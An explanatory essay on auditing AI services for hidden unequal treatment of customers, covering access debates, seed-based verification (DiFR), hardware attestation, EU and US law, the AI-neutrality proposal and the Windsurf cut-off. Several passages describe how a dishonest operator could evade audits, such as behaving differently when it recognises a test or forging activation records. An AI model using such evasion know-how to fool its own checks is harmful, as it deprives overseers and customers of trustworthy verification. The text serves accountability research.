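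Training alone can explain a difference between topics, like the one CrowdStrike found, but not a difference between two accounts that send the same prompt at the same time. Something in the service, such as stored memories, a router or a rule, must distinguish those accounts. The cause affects the remedy, because an operator can delete a rule in minutes but may have to retrain the model to fix a difference that came from training.

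### The dispute over black-box access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that auditors need to see more than a system's answers. An outsider can't test a filter separately from the model behind it, and can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs.

One of their examples is an auditor who wants to know whether a model panders to its users' politics. With black-box access, the auditor can only look for instances of pandering, and finding none may mean that the auditor asked the wrong questions. *White-box access* includes the model's weights and internal calculations. The auditor can train a classifier to tell from those calculations whether the user said they were conservative or liberal. If the classifier can't tell, the model probably isn't using the information, although a weak classifier would fail too.

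This check would miss a rule outside the model, such as a router that reads the user's profile. An auditor looking for hidden differential treatment may therefore learn more from what Casper and colleagues call *outside-the-box access*, which covers code, documentation, deployment details and the company's own test results. To prevent leaks, they suggest letting auditors run programs on a model without copying it, or work in secure rooms on the company's premises under confidentiality agreements.

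In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) hold that every auditor should have at least black-box access. The same training data can produce models that behave very differently, so auditors need to test the finished system to learn how it behaves. Queries are cheap and reveal few trade secrets, and auditors can reuse the same test after the developer redesigns the model.

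Outsiders can send queries without asking permission. Deeper access depends on the developer's discretion, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), and a company that decides what its auditors see can influence what they find. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) states that users and outside researchers often observe behaviour that controlled tests miss.

An operator that recognises an audit can make its system behave differently during it, as Volkswagen did with its cars in emissions tests. Cen and Alur therefore go too far when they say that black-box results are guaranteed to match how a system behaves in practice. They do agree with Casper and colleagues that queries cannot reveal a developer's intentions. Around 2017, for example, a Facebook ranking formula gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes, and the public only learned of the problems this caused from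 a whistleblower in 2021.

The access an auditor needs depends on the claim they want to support. The last row of this table covers server logs and hidden instructions, which *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) classes as "grey-box" evidence:

| Evidence | Claim it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to the auditor's queries | The service treated the test accounts or topics differently | The cause and the intent |
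| Training data | The developer used few examples from one group | How the finished model behaves |
| Training procedure | The developer rewarded a certain behaviour | Whether the model learned it |
| System design | The service contains a router or filter | How often it acts, and on whom |
| Model weights | The model itself reacts to the trigger | Rules outside the model |
| Server logs and hidden instructions | The service handled particular requests in a certain way | Whether the logs are complete |

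### Checking answers with a shared seed

Customers can check some of the operator's evidence for themselves. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, use the *seed*, a number that determines all the random choices a service makes while writing an answer. Their main method, Token-DiFR, works as follows:

1. The customer sends a prompt and a seed.
2. For each token, the service takes the model's score ℓ for every candidate and adds T × g, where T is the temperature and g is a random number determined by the seed. It picks the candidate with the highest total.
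3. A verifier runs the prompt and the finished answer through a trusted copy of the model and adds the same random numbers.
4. The verifier subtracts the total of the token that the service returned from the highest total. The gap is zero if the service returned the token that the verifier would have picked.
5. The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens, with a cap on very large ones, and compares the result with that of honest runs.

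Suppose "blue" has a score of 5.0 and "grey" 4.2, the temperature is 1, and the seed adds −0.3 to "blue" and +0.9 to "grey". The totals are 4.7 and 5.1, so an honest service returns "grey" even though "blue" is more probable. If the service returns "blue", the gap between the totals is 0.4.

Rounding differences can cause small gaps on an honest service, but more than 98% of tokens match exactly. To measure detection, the researchers used the AUC, the probability that a batch of tokens from an altered service scores higher than an honest batch. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. These are the results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models they tested:

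| Change to the service | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4-bit weights | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 8-bit storage of intermediate results | 0.83 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.77 |

For 4-bit weights, the AUC passed 0.999 at 300 tokens, about the length of a short e-mail. The change in temperature was easier to detect when the verifier used the same hardware and software as the service.

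In another version, Activation-DiFR, the service also sends a compressed record of the model's internal calculations. With this record, the researchers could detect 4-bit weights from two tokens. However, a dishonest service could write any text and calculate a valid record for it afterwards, so the record doesn't show that the model generated the text.

Both versions require the model's weights, and Token-DiFR also requires the seed and the code that picks the tokens. A developer can check its own service, and anyone can check an open-weight model, but outsiders cannot check Claude or GPT. The verifier also needs the complete input, so an instruction hidden from the verifier would cause a mismatch.

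No seed is needed at temperature zero, because the service always picks the most probable token. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues sent 2,000 prompts at this setting to each of five services running Llama 3.1 8B. Groq's answers were close to the full-precision model's, and SiliconFlow's were consistent with the 8-bit version it advertised. The other three differed more, but two of them used an older prompt format, which probably explains much of the gap. A dishonest operator could also pass this test by running the right model only at temperature zero.

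If services accepted seeds for ordinary requests, any customer could save an answer and have it checked later, so recognising a test would help an operator much less. If the operator moved some accounts to a cheaper model, the answers those accounts received would fail the check while other customers' answers passed.

### Hardware attestation

For closed models, the operator has to prove what it ran without handing over the weights. Cryptographic proofs can do this in principle, but they are far too slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that took about 44 minutes per token for a small Llama model.

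*Hardware attestation* relies on the chip instead. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) and *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describe the main steps:

1. The operator runs its service in a *trusted execution environment*, an isolated region that even the machine's operating system can't read or change.
2. The hardware calculates a *hash* of the code it loads. This is a short string that changes if anything in the code changes.
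3. The customer sends a fresh random number, which prevents the operator from reusing an old report.
4. The chip signs a report containing the hash and the random number, with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer.
5. The customer checks the signature and compares the hash with that of code that auditors have inspected.

The inspected code can then calculate a hash of the weights and add it to the report. In *Attestable Audit* (2026), an auditing program tests secret weights inside such an environment and certifies the results for that hash. Customers can then confirm, without seeing the weights, that the server loaded the same ones that were tested. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a report that ties each output to the model, the inputs and the system prompt.

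Customers still have to trust the manufacturer, and attackers can sometimes extract secrets from the hardware. Attestation also doesn't show that the code is fair. Suppose the attested program gives accounts on an old subscription half the usual reasoning time. Every customer receives the same valid report because the program is running as written, so customers learn about the rule only if somebody reads the code.

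The operator could also send some customers to ordinary servers, and those customers would notice only if they asked for a report and did not get a valid one. The report also would not show how long a request waited before it reached the chip.

Camargo proposes adding hashes of the operator's filters, rules and sampling settings to the report, and keeping a signed log of every change. Independent reviewers would read the actual rules. If they found no rule that depended on the account, and two customers received the same hashes, the customers could be fairly confident that they were getting the same service inside the attested environment.

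### Legal routes to the operator's evidence

According to *AI Forensics*, a regulator investigating an AI incident usually starts with only inputs and outputs and needs the company's cooperation to see more. The law can let the regulator demand that cooperation, as Arcep can with internet providers when it follows up Wehe complaints.

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, gives the European Commission similar powers over general-purpose AI models from August 2026. The Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model through its API or source code. But these powers serve to enforce the Act's own duties, such as those on documentation, copyright and safety, and those duties do not include equal treatment of customers.

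Article 5 of the Act bans some manipulative and deceptive techniques. Camargo points out that undisclosed steering would not automatically break this rule, because the rule also sets conditions about distorted behaviour and harm. The EU's Digital Markets Act bars designated "gatekeeper" companies from ranking their own products above similar ones from other companies. This provision covers ranking, indexing and crawling, so it would not obviously apply to a company that sold slower or weaker answers to a rival.

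A member of the US House of Representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. The act's full name includes the phrase "independent evaluation". A November paper, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), lists it only as introduced. Even if the act passes, an evaluation of a model's dangers may not cover how the operator treats different customers. The same paper cites an October Reuters report on a dispute over what independent reviews should make public.

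Outside testers face legal risk because they often break a service's terms, for example by opening accounts for people who don't exist. Two researchers who worked on Hannak and colleagues' study of shopping sites went to court over this. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal court in Washington held that breaking a consumer website's terms is not in itself a crime under the US computer fraud law. The ruling does not bind other courts, and a company can still close the accounts or sue for breach of contract.

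Cen and Alur note that the EU's Digital Services Act gives some researchers special access to data. But its audit and data-access rules apply to very large platforms and search engines, and they do not give researchers a general right to break an AI company's terms.

### AI neutrality and the Windsurf case

*AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026), published by the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator in January, proposes that Congress ban "unjust or unreasonable discrimination" by companies that sell access to AI models. The ban would cover price, speed, reliability and access to model versions, and would apply to "similarly situated" customers, including the company's own products. Companies could still charge more for faster service, but they would have to publish their prices, their reasons for refusing service and their rules for prioritizing requests. Such disclosures can reveal what tests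 would miss, as Anthropic's did with the hidden limit on Claude Fable 5.

Their main example is Windsurf, a start-up whose programming tool relied on Anthropic's Claude models. In early May 2025, the press reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf for $3 billion. Less than a month later, Anthropic gave Windsurf under a week's notice that it would lose direct access to some Claude models. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company was "prioritizing capacity for sustainable partnerships". Two days after the notice, Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". The OpenAI deal later fell through.

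Ramzanali and Rajan see a further motive for the cut-off, because Anthropic sells a competing tool, Claude Code. The cut-off was visible without any test, but only Anthropic's records could show how much each reason counted. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers* reports that every major provider has a policy that lets it disconnect app developers who compete with it. Ramzanali and Rajan also worry that a provider could quietly slow a competitor down instead of cutting it off.

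Brookings' *To unleash AI innovation stop model providers from picking the winners* calls for a similar ban. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) focuses on providers that compete with their own customers, can degrade their service, and are hard to replace. Opponents of regulation reply that no developer leads for long, so a mistreated customer can move to a better model. Ramzanali and Rajan answer that even a few months of dominance can ruin a start-up.

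A stronger objection is that safety sometimes requires unequal treatment. A provider may want to give a vetted security company help with hacking that it refuses to everyone else. Ramzanali and Rajan say their rule should allow exceptions for fraud and security risks, but their draft bill does not clearly provide them. They wrote that nothing in the law requires a company to "protect against malicious" activity, but presumably meant that nothing prevents a company from doing so. A court might still find it reasonable to restrict help with hacking. Limits on helping others build advanced models would be harder to judge, because they can both reduce a danger and hold back a competitor.

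Capacity is a similar problem. The bill allows a company to ration access when it has too few chips to serve everyone, but forbids it to favour its own products, investors or partners. Ramzanali and Rajan conclude that Anthropic could not have cut off Windsurf under their rule. That is less certain than they suggest, because the bill doesn't define "similarly situated", and Anthropic could argue that a customer about to join its main rival is in a different situation from the rest.

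### How an operator could show that it has no unfair preference

Haupt, in *The Self-Preferencing Prohibition as a Fairness Provision*, proposes a way for a platform to show that it does not favour its own products in rankings. The platform may rank its own product higher if customers are more likely to want it, but ownership must not affect the ranking in any other way. For each search, the platform logs the products it considered, who owned them, the ranking rule and what the customer did. It then takes three steps:

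1. *Screen for proxies.* The platform measures how closely each product feature is associated with ownership. A feature such as "shipped by the platform" may be so closely associated that using it directly in the ranking would favour the platform's own products.
2. *Estimate demand.* The platform ranks products at random for a small share of traffic, such as 0.01%, and records how often customers click or buy in each position.
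3. *Test the rule.* The platform checks whether its declared rule, combined with these estimates, explains the rankings in the rest of its traffic.

Suppose the random rankings show that customers buy the platform's own cable 12% of the time when it is ranked first, and a rival's cable 10% of the time when that one is ranked first. The platform may then rank its own cable first. If both figures were 10% and the platform's cable still came first more often than the declared rule predicted, the platform would fail the test.

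If 0.01% of searches get random rankings, a million searches provide only 100 of them, so a small platform would learn little. It could still pass the last step, which requires only that the test fails to reject its declared rule. An equivalence test would be stricter. The regulator also has to trust the logs, though attested software could make them harder to falsify.

Haupt extends the method to AI agents that choose shops or products for their users. The extension does not cover access to a model, but a company could keep similar records of each customer's price tier, model version, waiting time and any loss of access. Anthropic could have used such records to support its explanation that it cut off Windsurf because of limited capacity, by showing that it also cut off customers of similar size that no rival was trying to buy.
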